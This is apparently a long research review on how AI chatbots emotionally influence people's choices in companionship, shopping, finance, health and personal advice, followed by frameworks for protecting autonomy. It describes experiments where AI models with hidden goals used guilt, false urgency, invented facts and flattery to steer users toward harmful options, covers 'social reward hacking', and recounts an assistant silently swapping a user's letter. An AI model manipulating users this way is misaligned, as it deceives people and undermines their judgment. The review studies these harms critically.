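Another approach is to involve users more in the decision. Han and Ko (2025), in *Consumer Autonomy in Generative AI Services*, report two experiments with 708 people in total. Emphasizing that the user and the AI shared responsibility made people feel more autonomous than explanations or requests for feedback did, and also raised their trust and satisfaction. But these results are people's ratings rather than measures of their decisions. Someone told they share responsibility may feel freer and also end up taking the blame for advice that a company designed.

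## Does emotional influence differ between settings?

The experiments on companionship, feeds, shopping and advice used different people, models and measures, so a large effect in one setting is poor evidence that people are more open to influence there. Two research teams made a fairer comparison with human participants, and each used a single experimental design to test several kinds of decision. Their results don't cover companionship or social media feeds.

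### Choosing products and handling personal problems

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical problems with an AI built on GPT-4o. About half had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others had to choose how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

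Each problem came with four options, of which the researchers considered one best and three harmful. For product choices, the harmful options were a product that resembled an online scam, one that exceeded the user's budget and needs, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. For personal problems, the harmful options were avoiding the problem, venting without reflecting on it, and blaming oneself. The best option there was to take practical steps and seek support from other people.

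Participants rated the options on a ten-point scale, talked to the AI for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The neutral version of the AI was told to give unbiased help. The manipulative version had a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third version had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

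The researchers counted a shift as harmful when a person's top-rated option changed from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| Version of the AI | Harmful shifts, products | Harmful shifts, personal problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with listed tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation in financial decisions, possibly because they trust an AI to be objective about prices and features. But people choosing products also made more harmful shifts with the neutral AI. Compared with the neutral AI, manipulation raised the rate of harmful shifts by 33.1 percentage points for products and 29.5 for personal problems.

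The researchers also measured the difference with Cohen's h, which gives more weight to a change near 0% or 100% than to an equal change near 50%:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of harmful shifts with the manipulative AI and p₂ the share with the neutral one. h is 1.801 − 1.122 = 0.68 for products and 1.416 − 0.732 = 0.68 for personal problems. Manipulation multiplied the share of harmful shifts by 2.2 for products and by 3.3 for personal problems. The claim that financial decisions are more vulnerable therefore rests largely on their higher baseline, the share of harmful shifts with the neutral AI.

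The paper's abstract gives different figures for products, 62.3% with the manipulative AI and 35.8% with the neutral one. The figures in the table match the paper's detailed results, so they are probably correct. With the abstract's figures, h for products would be only 0.54, and manipulation would look less effective for products than for personal problems.

The groups were too small to show whether the two kinds of decision are equally vulnerable. Each had only 37 to 41 people, so the 3.6-point difference between the effect sizes (33.1 and 29.5) has a margin of error of at least 16 points either way.

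Some of the results do support the researchers' conclusion. The neutral AI moved people towards the best option in 31.7% of product choices and 28.2% of personal ones, while the manipulative AI did so in only 5.3% and 11.7%. Manipulation therefore prevented more good changes for products (h = 0.73) than for personal problems (h = 0.42), although the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance.

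The neutral AI wasn't a reliable guide to products either, since it was followed by nearly as many harmful shifts as good ones. One reason may be that the products were harder to tell apart. Before the conversation, people rated the best product only about 0.7 points above the one the manipulative AI would promote, compared with a gap of about 1.2 points for personal problems. An unbranded fitness tracker at a suspiciously low price can look like a bargain, but most people can probably see what is wrong with blaming themselves for everything.

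### Who noticed the manipulation

When describing their impressions of the AI, some participants raised the possibility that it had a hidden motive, without being asked directly. Among people choosing products, 13.2% of those who used the manipulative AI did so, compared with 28.9% of those who used the version given a list of tactics. For personal problems, the figures were 8.1% and 9.8%.

Most of this difference comes from the version with listed tactics, where 11 of 38 people choosing products mentioned a motive, compared with 4 of 41 discussing personal problems. The list evidently made the AI's sales talk easier to spot without making it more effective. At least three-quarters of people in every group still called the AI helpful.

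Manipulation is plausibly harder to notice in a personal conversation than in a shop. Shoppers know that sellers want their money, but few people would wonder who benefits if they stop speaking to a friend. Sabour and colleagues point out that a company could benefit if people who withdraw from their friends come to depend on its chatbot.

The AI's tactics also varied with the problem. It more often diverted attention from drawbacks or justified them when discussing products, such as fitness trackers, and more often used guilt when discussing personal problems. Its most common tactic for both was what the researchers call pleasure induction, such as asking people to imagine how happy an option would make them. It used this tactic in 45.8% of replies about personal problems and 29.8% of replies about products.

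The experiment is less informative about who is vulnerable in each domain. The researchers tested whether 27 factors, including age, personality and trust in AI, predicted people's shifts. Lower self-esteem predicted worse product choices, and a stronger sense of obligation to return favours predicted better choices about personal problems. No other factor was statistically significant. With 27 tests in each domain, one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

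The hypothetical problems also limit what the experiment can show about autonomy. The researchers decided which option was best, but someone who has just quarrelled with a friend may want to vent and be glad of it later. They also sensibly excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them from distress, but that group includes some of the people most likely to need emotional support from a chatbot.

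### Policy, investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues used the same basic procedure in policy, finance and health, with far more participants. People gave an opinion from 0 to 100, talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards, and gave their opinion again. The policy questions concerned real issues in each country. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two fictitious supplements. One was more effective, and the other had fewer or better-known side effects.

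Both the AI and the cards argued for one side, which was sometimes the side a person already favoured. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if the person started on the other side and crossed the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 was a flip but a move from 5 to 45 was not.

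| Outcome | Information cards | AI given only the goal | AI told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Compared with the cards, an AI told to use manipulative tactics multiplied the odds of a strengthened belief by 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health. Finance again looks by far the most vulnerable, in large part because the cards, which served as the baseline, worked much better in health than in finance. After talking to this AI, more people had strengthened their beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%).

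The cards differed between domains. The supplement cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, while the fund cards gave the views of financial analysts. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the reviews may have been more appealing.

Flipped beliefs are better evidence that the AI was unusually persuasive about finance. The static cards flipped beliefs about as often in finance as in policy, but the AI flipped them much more often in finance. The researchers suggest that conversation may have helped people understand technical details that the cards left unclear. If so, some of the effect came from explanation, which can be legitimate, although this AI used it to serve a hidden goal.

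### Why the health results partly reversed

In the health experiments, the AI given only the goal strengthened beliefs significantly less often than the cards did. It also flipped them less often, though that difference was not significant. An AI told to use manipulative tactics flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but it had no detectable advantage in strengthening them.

Participants also thought less of the AI in health. They rated the version with only the goal 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it keep closely to the supplied information. This may have protected people, but its effect is hard to separate from that of a dull conversation and an unusually good set of cards.

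People's actions changed less than their beliefs. In finance, 62% of people who had talked to the AI that used manipulative tactics risked a small bonus on their investment plan, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. The AI also made people more likely to sign a policy petition, but it had no significant effect on donations to a campaign group or on spending part of the bonus on a supplement.

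Even these actions don't all measure the same thing. Risking the bonus shows confidence in a plan, whether or not the plan follows the AI's advice. The researchers also counted a request to see a professional adviser as a sign of influence in finance and health. Seeing an adviser may be a good way to check what an AI has said, so an increase in requests wouldn't necessarily be harmful. The AI had no significant effect on these requests.

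### Differences between countries

Every outcome differed between at least two of the three countries. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. Participants in India were more likely to act on their views about policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened those views.

However, these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards. They show that participants responded differently to the task as a whole across countries, but not whether they differed in susceptibility to AI. Each country also had its own policy questions, and the funds offered to Indian participants had different names and expected returns. The bonus may have been worth more to people in one country than in another.

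Akbulut and colleagues are right that results from one country may not apply elsewhere. But finding out where AI manipulation works best would require comparing how much the AI and card results differ in each country.

### Why counting tactics didn't predict success

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, where using more of them didn't change more minds. In finance, instructing the AI to manipulate strengthened significantly more beliefs, and in health it both strengthened and flipped more. Nobody knows how often the AI used manipulative tactics in those conversations, so the finding about tactics may not extend beyond policy.

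The count also covered only eight tactics, among them appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform. The cards and both versions of the AI also presented facts selected to favour one side, but the count did not include this. If one-sided information accounted for most of the influence, adding a few appeals to fear would make little difference.

The correlations between individual tactics and success are also hard to interpret because an AI may turn to fear or guilt when someone is already resisting its arguments. These tactics would then look ineffective even if they helped a little. Some people may notice such an appeal and become suspicious. Errors in counting the tactics could also hide a relationship. The AI judge that did the counting was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

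### Manipulation by simulated assistants

A benchmark can cover more situations than an experiment with human participants, but it replaces the participants with another AI. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among emotional support, consumer advice, life planning, civic issues and decisions with unclear rules. GPT-4o played the user, whose personality and psychological weaknesses were written in advance. Each conversation lasted four turns.

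GPT-4o also scored the conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics. Life planning, consumer advice and civic issues had the highest totals, averaging more than 26.5 out of 150. In these categories, models used more than five tactics per conversation, including invented facts and false claims of authority. In emotional support, they relied more on flattery and encouraging dependence.

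A lower total for emotional support doesn't mean it is safer, because the total rises with the number of tactics a model uses. Scenarios with prices, qualifications or statistics to distort therefore tend to score higher. A companion that only encourages dependence can score at most 10 on that tactic, however well it works.

Yue and colleagues also scored how well the simulated user kept its independent judgment. Among the 15 tactics, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence correlated most strongly with lower independence scores (−0.81 and −0.73). But each additional point for invented facts or false authority was associated with a larger loss of independence. GPT-4o acted as both the user and the judge, so these associations may partly reflect one model's tendencies, and real people may resist different tactics.

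The benchmark is better at comparing models. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each averaged more than 30 points. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite comparable general abilities, so a capable model need not be especially manipulative. The scores don't show how often the models manipulate people in ordinary use, because each scenario gave the model a hidden instruction about its main objective. The judge also read the model's private reasoning, which a user wouldn't normally see.

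### The tone people prefer

Whether a warm reply is manipulative may depend partly on whether the person wants warmth at that moment. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, Huang, Xu and Hong (2026) asked 51 people to choose among unemotional, moderately emotional and deeply emotional replies in 12 situations. The researchers tried to keep the length, facts and amount of advice similar so that the replies would differ mainly in tone.

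Preferences for emotional depth varied significantly with the situation (p = 0.002). People tended to choose deeply emotional replies to news of a promotion or a dream job offer, and moderately emotional replies when someone regretted past mistakes. After a break-up, relatively more people wanted moderate or unemotional replies. But no two situations differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, so these examples are only suggestive.

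The moderately and deeply emotional styles both received average satisfaction ratings of about 8, compared with 5 for the unemotional one. Opinions of the deeply emotional replies varied more. Huang and colleagues recommend a moderate tone as the default and suggest letting users adjust it. Fourteen participants came to prefer a more emotional style during the study, while nine who had initially wanted deep emotion settled on a moderate level.

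These preferences are for single replies prepared in advance, so they can't show which tone leaves people's judgment intact. People may even prefer a tone that impairs their judgment. For example, someone with a dream job offer might enjoy an excited reply most when they still need to read the contract. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, the level of warmth that people found most engaging also produced the most attachment.

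### Why the effect sizes can't be ranked

Comparing effect sizes across the experiments may be misleading. Expressed as Cohen's h, the effect is about 0.71 for a persuasive chatbot on book choice, 0.68 for manipulation in product choices and personal problems, and about 0.49 for personal arguments in the stock-ranking experiment. From these figures, one might infer that people resist AI better when investing than when buying books.

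But the experiments had different comparison groups. The book experiment compared a persuasive chatbot with a neutral one, while the stock experiment compared two persuasive AIs, only one of which used personal details. The 0.49 therefore excludes any effect of the general arguments. The stock experiment might have found a much larger effect if it had used a neutral AI for comparison.

Percentages can mislead in a similar way. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. This is a relative increase, so it isn't directly comparable to the 34 percentage points that persuasion added in the book experiment. If 20% of customers would have bought the product after reading the original, a 32% relative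 increase would bring the share to 26.4%, a rise of 6.4 points.

The outcomes are even harder to compare. Relationship-seeking AI increased sadness at parting by 6 points out of 100, and there is no sensible way to compare that with a number of unwanted books. A small increase in attachment could matter more than a large effect on a cheap purchase if it lasted for years, but less if it faded within a week. Most of the experiments ended too soon to measure how long the effects lasted.

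People's opinions of an AI can differ from its effect on their behaviour, so comparing its influence between settings requires a shared measure of behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some did not discuss it. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they gave.

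People who notice manipulation do not always resist it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which describes a tool for warning people about manipulative chatbots, separately measures whether participants recognise a manipulative message and how often they choose the option the chatbot steers them towards. Most earlier experiments measured only one of these outcomes or used general questions about influence.

The table below therefore compares the kinds of evidence available for each setting, without ranking the settings by risk.

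| | Emotional support | Recommendation | Decision task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route of influence | Warmth, agreement, signs of personal interest and appeals not to leave | Selection and order of items, and slanted descriptions of them | Personal arguments, one-sided facts and agreement with the user's plan |
| Outcome measured | Sadness at parting, reliance, wish for AI companionship and wellbeing | Anger, political attitudes, engagement and choice of product | Changes in beliefs, rankings and values, and advice people say they followed |
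| Time scale | Usually one session to a month | Moments to about a week for emotional effects of feeds, and one session for shopping | Usually minutes, with some follow-ups after two or three weeks |
| Detectability | People notice warmth but may not suspect a motive behind it | Most people missed changes to their feed or a shopping chatbot's bias | People noticed personal arguments, but few mentioned a hidden motive |
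| Strength of evidence | Good for small average changes in attachment, weak for addiction and rare severe harm | Good for the effects of ranking and persuasive chatbots, weak for emotional wording alone | Good for short-term changes of mind, weak for lasting effects and for the separate role of emotion |

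## Frameworks for preserving human judgment

An experiment can show that an AI changed someone's choice, but not whether the change was acceptable. Several research groups have proposed frameworks for judging this and for designing AI accordingly. They disagree about what most needs protecting: a person's skills, values, relationships, feelings or authorship of their decisions. The frameworks rest mostly on argument, and nobody appears to have tested any of them as a whole with real users.

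### Skills and values in decision support

Buijsman and colleagues study skilled judgment within one domain and divide autonomy there into two parts. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in the domain. Authentic value-formation is the ability to form values and preferences there that are genuinely one's own.

An AI can weaken competence immediately, by failing without warning, or gradually, by leaving people with too little practice. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite, an AI's prompts helped students give each other useful feedback. After the researchers removed the prompts, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. The researchers didn't measure long-term effects, so the experiment can't show that anyone lost a skill, but the students had apparently learned less than their assisted work suggested.

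Changes in values are harder to detect. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people must at least be able to notice such a change, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits who they are. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people used a biased writing assistant to write about whether social media is good for society, and their own opinions moved towards the assistant's. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't.

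Awareness alone isn't enough to preserve human judgment, though. Participants in the stock-ranking experiment noticed that the AI was using their personal details, but they didn't realize it would have used those details to defend any ranking.

Buijsman and colleagues recommend several design patterns, including building in "defeaters", pieces of information that give the user a reason to doubt an output. For example, NarxCare screens patients' medication purchases for signs of opioid addiction, but it can wrongly count painkillers bought for a pet. With a separate check for veterinary prescriptions, the doctor would know when to distrust the result.

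Another approach is to give the person and the AI separate tasks, because people pay less attention when their only job is to correct a machine. In one study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft. In a breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI examined the scans independently, and either could refer a patient for more tests. This took less work than using two radiologists and made the screening more sensitive.

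The other patterns are regular practice without the AI, systems that adapt to the user's values, and "positive friction", which means deliberate interruptions that encourage reflection.

A chatbot designed this way would tell the person thinking of quitting that it had only their side of the story, from one bad evening. The person would write down their reasons and a provisional answer before seeing the chatbot's view, and the chatbot would separately calculate how long their savings would last. Before drafting a resignation letter, it would ask whether their priorities had changed during the conversation.

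Buijsman and colleagues concede that evidence for defeaters and friction is still lacking. Some warnings also work better for medical scans than for career advice. Software can flag a scan that looks unlike its training data, but a complaint about a bad boss looks ordinary even when the resulting advice is wrong for that user. Adapting to a user's values could also encourage sycophancy. A chatbot that adopted the values someone expressed on a terrible evening might treat their wish to leave their job as settled.

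### When a relationship changes what people want

Many people grow fond of chatbots. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, also helped develop a framework for relationships between people and AI. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual approach to alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want, wrongly treats people's goals as fixed. Over a long relationship, an AI changes both those goals and people's judgment of how well it serves them. Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the person and the AI influence each other.

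The main danger is what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it has more to clean up. In the social version, an AI uses flattery or other social cues to shape what people want, gaining longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of users' long-term wellbeing. This can happen without the AI or the user intending it.

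Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas, one for each need in self-determination theory. For competence, an AI may have to choose between what users want now and what will help them grow. For autonomy, the question is how people can make their own choices while the AI reshapes their preferences. For relatedness, the question is how to weigh AI companionship against human relationships.

Suppose a week of sympathetic conversations with a chatbot has turned a person's complaints about one manager into a settled hatred of the job. If the chatbot simply helped them quit, it would be satisfying a wish it had helped create. A socioaffective design might show them how differently they had described the job a week earlier and suggest discussing it with someone who knows them. Kirk and colleagues would also let an AI use rational persuasion with people who ask for help changing.

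The four-week trial supports part of this framework, because its relationship-seeking AI changed what people wanted from AI in general. However, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard in practice to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence. They want systems that detect harmful patterns and help users recognize dynamics they wouldn't endorse on reflection. But tracking changes in someone's feelings and wishes requires an intimate record of them, which a company could also use to sell things.

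Gabriel and colleagues offer more specific rules for emotional dependence, which they define as an attachment that makes parting with an assistant very difficult or even impossible, unlike a child's harmless attachment to a toy. A dependent user may be unable to weigh the assistant's advice freely. People also become dependent on each other, but a friend who exploits this risks the other person's anger or loss of respect. A user's anger or disappointment doesn't restrain an AI assistant in the same way.

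They make three recommendations. Developers should not deliberately design assistants to create dependence, for example by having them claim to have missed the user. Researchers and developers should look for ways to test for dependence and reduce it, perhaps borrowing from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance. They should also work out what meaningful consent requires, because people can't foresee when they accept the terms of service how a year of conversations will affect them.

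A chatbot that followed these rules could comfort the person thinking of quitting their job, but it couldn't tell them it would enjoy having them around all day. The decision might resemble shared decision-making in medicine. The chatbot would supply facts about notice periods and the job market, and the person would supply their values and circumstances.

The ban on deliberate design would miss much of the problem, because preference training can make a model warm without anyone planning it. Gabriel and colleagues accept that dependence can arise unintentionally, so the tests matter more than the ban. They also argue that a company may owe dependent users something like a professional's duty of care. For example, a visually impaired person may turn down a mobility programme because an AI assistant helps them get around, and then be stranded if the company withdraws the assistant. Companies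 don't usually accept such duties, and without them an AI assistant resembles a therapist mostly in tone.

### Who decides what a feeling means

Some frameworks protect people's authority over their own emotions. In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, Kim (2026) describes an automated system that gave a job candidate's video interview a low score for enthusiasm. The candidate told Kim that she had been nervous and that restraint was a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to contest the score. She lacked what Kim calls affective sovereignty, the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions.

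Kim builds this right into the quantity that an emotion-reading system tries to minimise:

total risk = prediction loss + override cost + manipulation penalty

Prediction loss is the usual penalty for a wrong guess. The override cost applies when the system contradicts the user's own account of a feeling, and the manipulation penalty applies when it influences the user's emotions by coercion or deception.

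Suppose a chatbot calculates an 80% chance that the person thinking of quitting is burnt out, but the person says they have just had a bad week. The penalties in the table are invented and include 0.3 for interrupting the person with a question.

| Reply | Prediction loss | Override cost | Manipulation penalty | Interruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're burnt out" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
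| "Only I can see how burnt out you are" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 |
| "Yes, just a bad week" | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "Could it be more than that?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The override cost makes asking the best choice. Without it, the first reply would have the lowest cost, at 0.2. In Kim's design, the system should abstain and ask whenever it is uncertain or about to act against the user's stated preferences. The user can then confirm, correct or reject its reading.

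However, a penalty protects users less than a right would. If the person had told the chatbot to stop asking questions, the remaining reply with the lowest penalty in the table would go against that request. Kim's approach therefore also needs fixed rules, and Kim proposes a machine-readable contract in which users can specify which emotions a system may ask about and how often it may interrupt.

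The tests so far are computer simulations. With the full set of checks, the system contradicted the user in 14.1% of cases, down from 32.4%, and its rate of repeating mistakes after a correction fell from 36.4% to 13.2%. The system also left about 70% of decisions to the user, which Kim considers a sign of respect.

But a system that usually asks has fewer chances to contradict the user. If the 14.1% is a share of all decisions, the system contradicted the user in nearly half of the 30% of decisions it made itself, a higher rate than before. Real users might also tire of the questions. Kim planned a study with 48 people but had not yet carried it out.

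It is also unclear what the score measures. In *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* (2026), Kim defines it as the share of conversational turns in which the system interprets an emotion before the user does. A chatbot that told people they were wrong about their feelings could still score perfectly, as long as it let them describe those feelings first.

Kim admits in the same essay that the score misses a subtler kind of influence. In a Stanford study by Moore and colleagues, 36.3% of chatbot messages restated the user's own words in a more polished and confident form. If someone says that work has been "a bit much lately, I don't know", the chatbot might reply that they feel overwhelmed by their job. This reply doesn't contradict them, but it may end their search for the right word too soon, whereas therapists wait after reflecting people's words back. Kim cites research suggesting that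 the search itself helps people regulate emotion.

In *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* (2026), Kim defends affective sovereignty against the objection that people often misread their own feelings, arguing that having the final say doesn't require being infallible. The essay draws on work by Keito Inoshita, who points out that people often disagree when labeling the same expression of emotion. Collecting more labels gives a better picture of the disagreement but doesn't necessarily remove it, so a system that is 94% confident in "sadness" may have learned only which label people choose most often. Kim adds that even a highly reliable system would have no automatic right to settle what someone's feelings mean.

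This reply is convincing for feelings but doesn't extend to facts, such as how long someone's savings will last. A chatbot could also shape a feeling first and defer to it later. If a week of sympathy has convinced someone that they are burnt out, agreeing with them has no override cost. Only the manipulation penalty could apply here, and it depends on a definition of manipulation that philosophers still dispute.

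### Vulnerable situations instead of vulnerable groups

A person's need for protection can change faster than any label applied to them. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) criticize two common ways of protecting users. The first restricts empathy or sensitive topics for everyone, which removes comfort that helps some people and may drive them to less regulated products. The second applies special rules to listed groups, such as minors or people with psychiatric diagnoses. It misses anyone outside those groups, including someone who was fine in January but is vulnerable in March because they lost their job.

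Xu and colleagues want AI to respond to vulnerability situations rather than to vulnerable groups. Such a situation depends on the user's condition, the topic, how the relationship is developing, and product features such as memory and constant availability. They describe five kinds: physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy and relational. Group membership can still raise the basic level of protection. This matters most for children, who may form their expectations of relationships over thousands of conversations that each look harmless on their own.

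In an autonomy situation, the concern is whether a decision is really the user's own. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI can threaten this. In stealth influence, it shapes a decision through framing, order or warmth without the person noticing. A chatbot might repeatedly describe quitting as the way for someone to be kind to themselves, until they believe the idea was theirs. In substitution, the AI gradually takes over deciding. Someone who has asked it about every email and quarrel for a year may also let it decide whether they should quit, without forming reasons of their own.

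The distinction matters because openness can expose stealth influence but may do little about substitution. A person can know exactly what the chatbot recommends and why, and still have stopped thinking for themselves. Xu and colleagues want an AI to prevent stealth influence by keeping alternatives visible and never presenting one option as the caring choice, and to prevent substitution by supporting people's reasoning instead of supplying conclusions.

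For the person who comes home upset, both emotions and autonomy may be at stake, so the chatbot should calmly acknowledge their distress before discussing the decision. If they also say that only the chatbot understands them, it should avoid claiming a special bond and encourage contact with other people. If they are calm a week later and just want help comparing two contracts, it can drop most of this caution.

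Xu and colleagues also set limits on the AI. It should infer only what it needs for its reply, let its assessments expire, allow users to challenge them, and use mild, reversible measures where possible. But growing attachment becomes visible only over many conversations, and a system whose assessments expire will have difficulty detecting it. The software could record events, such as cancelled plans with friends, without labelling the user "dependent", but even these records would be sensitive. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems can't reliably do what they propose.

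### Recommenders that question a user's wishes

*Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* (Lara and del Valle, 2026) applies the idea of reflection to recommender systems. Most of these systems treat clicks and viewing time as evidence of what people want. Lara and del Valle object that people's choices often differ from what they want to want, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires. Someone may want to watch another video but wish they wanted to go to bed. A system that learns from the extra video strengthens the first desire and ties the person to their past behaviour.

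Asking users to rate items helps only a little, because they can rate only what the system shows them. Someone who sees only romantic films cannot use ratings to say they would like to develop a taste for historical ones.

Lara and del Valle propose a "Socratic" recommender that discusses preferences before suggesting anything. In their sample dialogue, the system lists five preferences it has inferred from a viewer's past choices, including one for philosophical films over easy entertainment. The viewer says they also like action and visual effects. The system points out that these preferences may conflict and asks for a ranking. The viewer puts philosophy first, and the system then makes its recommendations.

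Such a feed might show the person thinking of quitting that their recent clicks suggest they want a new career but fear debt, then prompt them to choose which matters more. If they chose avoiding debt, it could show vacancies at their current employer and free courses before paid retraining.

Nobody has tested this design with users. Lara and del Valle admit that people may prefer something easier and that companies have little financial reason to slow their customers down. The list of inferred preferences could also influence people. Someone told that they seem to value novelty may start to find their job dull. The company also learns which arguments will work on a customer from the same conversation that helps the customer reflect. In the book-buying experiment, the persuasive chatbot used readers' tastes to promote sponsored books.

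### Individual or relational autonomy?

The frameworks disagree about how far autonomy depends on other people. Buijsman and colleagues treat autonomy as self-governance and judge a change of values by whether it fits the person's own identity. Relational theories, which feminist philosophers developed, emphasize that relationships and social conditions can support or damage people's capacity to decide. Xu and colleagues adopt this view. Gabriel and colleagues say it contributed to the rise of shared decision-making in medicine.

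Relational theorists argue that a person can sincerely endorse a decision because poverty or a controlling partner has left them no real alternative. Asking only whether they endorse it would miss this. *Regulating AI in Mental Health* draws on the ethics of care to make a related criticism that responsible-AI work concentrates on decisions, autonomy and privacy but overlooks how AI stirs people's emotions.

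Individual accounts can partly address this, since a value someone holds only because of hidden pressure isn't authentic. They can also cover open pressure. For example, Buijsman and colleagues point out that doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises may risk their licences, which limits their autonomy however good their judgment is.

The opposite worry is that relational theories let outsiders overrule people by disapproving of their relationships. Someone who prefers a chatbot to a critical family may understand that choice fully. Xu and colleagues reply that a system should treat the user's description of their life as evidence rather than as a symptom, and let the user dispute its assessment.

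Under a relational approach, the chatbot would check the savings of the person thinking of quitting, but also ask whether anyone was pressing them to stay or leave and whom they could talk to. They should be free not to answer.

### Felt or actual control?

Kirk and colleagues draw on self-determination theory, which gives great weight to the experience of acting freely. Xu and colleagues warn that a person who has handed over their judgment may be completely satisfied, so neither satisfaction nor consent proves that a decision is their own.

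*The extended hollowed mind* defines "cognitive sovereignty", a kind of actual control, as the practice of setting goals, checking an AI's outputs and overruling it when necessary. People keep this control when a good argument persuades them, but lose it if they accept an answer uncritically or can't reconstruct the reasons for it.

The objection to relying on felt control is that a product can make people feel in control when they aren't, as when an assistant replaced a cancellation letter with a suspension letter without telling users, and most people sent it. Defenders can reply that the feeling still matters. People who have to verify every sentence may formally gain control but feel that the process belongs to someone else, and they may soon stop checking.

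One objection to protecting actual control is that experts could declare contented people unfree. This is a serious risk if the experts judge the decision itself, but they can test people's abilities instead. For example, they can ask someone who is resigning to close the chat, explain why they are leaving, and say what would change their mind. Someone who passes such a test may still make a choice that others consider foolish.

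Protecting users' actual control therefore seems better than protecting their feeling of control. When users feel they have lost control, that is still a useful warning, but they can also feel in control when they aren't.

### Is friction respect or paternalism?

Many of these researchers want AI to slow people down sometimes. *Governance-ready AI in mental health* likewise proposes "reflective friction" to keep chatbots from endorsing harmful thoughts. But an adult who asks for a resignation letter is usually entitled to one, and a designer who delays it has decided that the adult needs to think more. Gabriel and colleagues also warn against assistants that paternalistically make decisions that conflict with people's own view of their interests.

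Lara and del Valle reply that a Socratic recommender would only ask people whether their preferences are consistent, whether they understand the consequences and whether they have considered alternatives, without telling them what to prefer. The two concede that this questioning isn't entirely neutral, because it assumes a view of what good deliberation involves. They would also let users switch it off.

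This is a good reply as long as the questions don't favor any answer. A chatbot that asks "Are you sure?" when someone wants to quit, but never when they decide to stay, is steering them. Even open questioning can strongly influence what people do. In the startup experiment, far fewer people sent the letter they had asked for when the assistant challenged their decision.

People may also use the off switch just when they most need to slow down. Letting them choose the friction in advance would partly solve this. In a calm moment, the person thinking of quitting could tell the chatbot to wait until morning before helping with any resignation letter. The delay would be their own rule, though they should still be able to cancel it that night. Friction becomes paternalistic when the user can't get past it, except perhaps in emergencies, where Xu and colleagues put physical safety above every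 other aim of the conversation.

### What the frameworks require in each setting

None of the frameworks gives a full set of rules for all three settings. The requirements below are a synthesis of them, and none of the researchers proposes it in this form.

An AI that gives emotional support should accept people's accounts of their feelings without assuming that every belief or plan based on those feelings is correct. It shouldn't claim a unique bond with people or discourage them from leaving. Its developers should test for dependence over months, not only for satisfaction after a chat. The person who came home upset could then get comfort that evening, describe the problem in their own words and feel no guilt about closing the app to phone a friend.

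Recommenders should let people see and correct the preferences the system has inferred, including what they would like to want in future. They should also keep alternatives visible and not exploit a bad mood to sell something. For example, a feed could prompt a person to say whether they want to see retraining courses, and it wouldn't show them advertisements for loans after a week of angry clicks.

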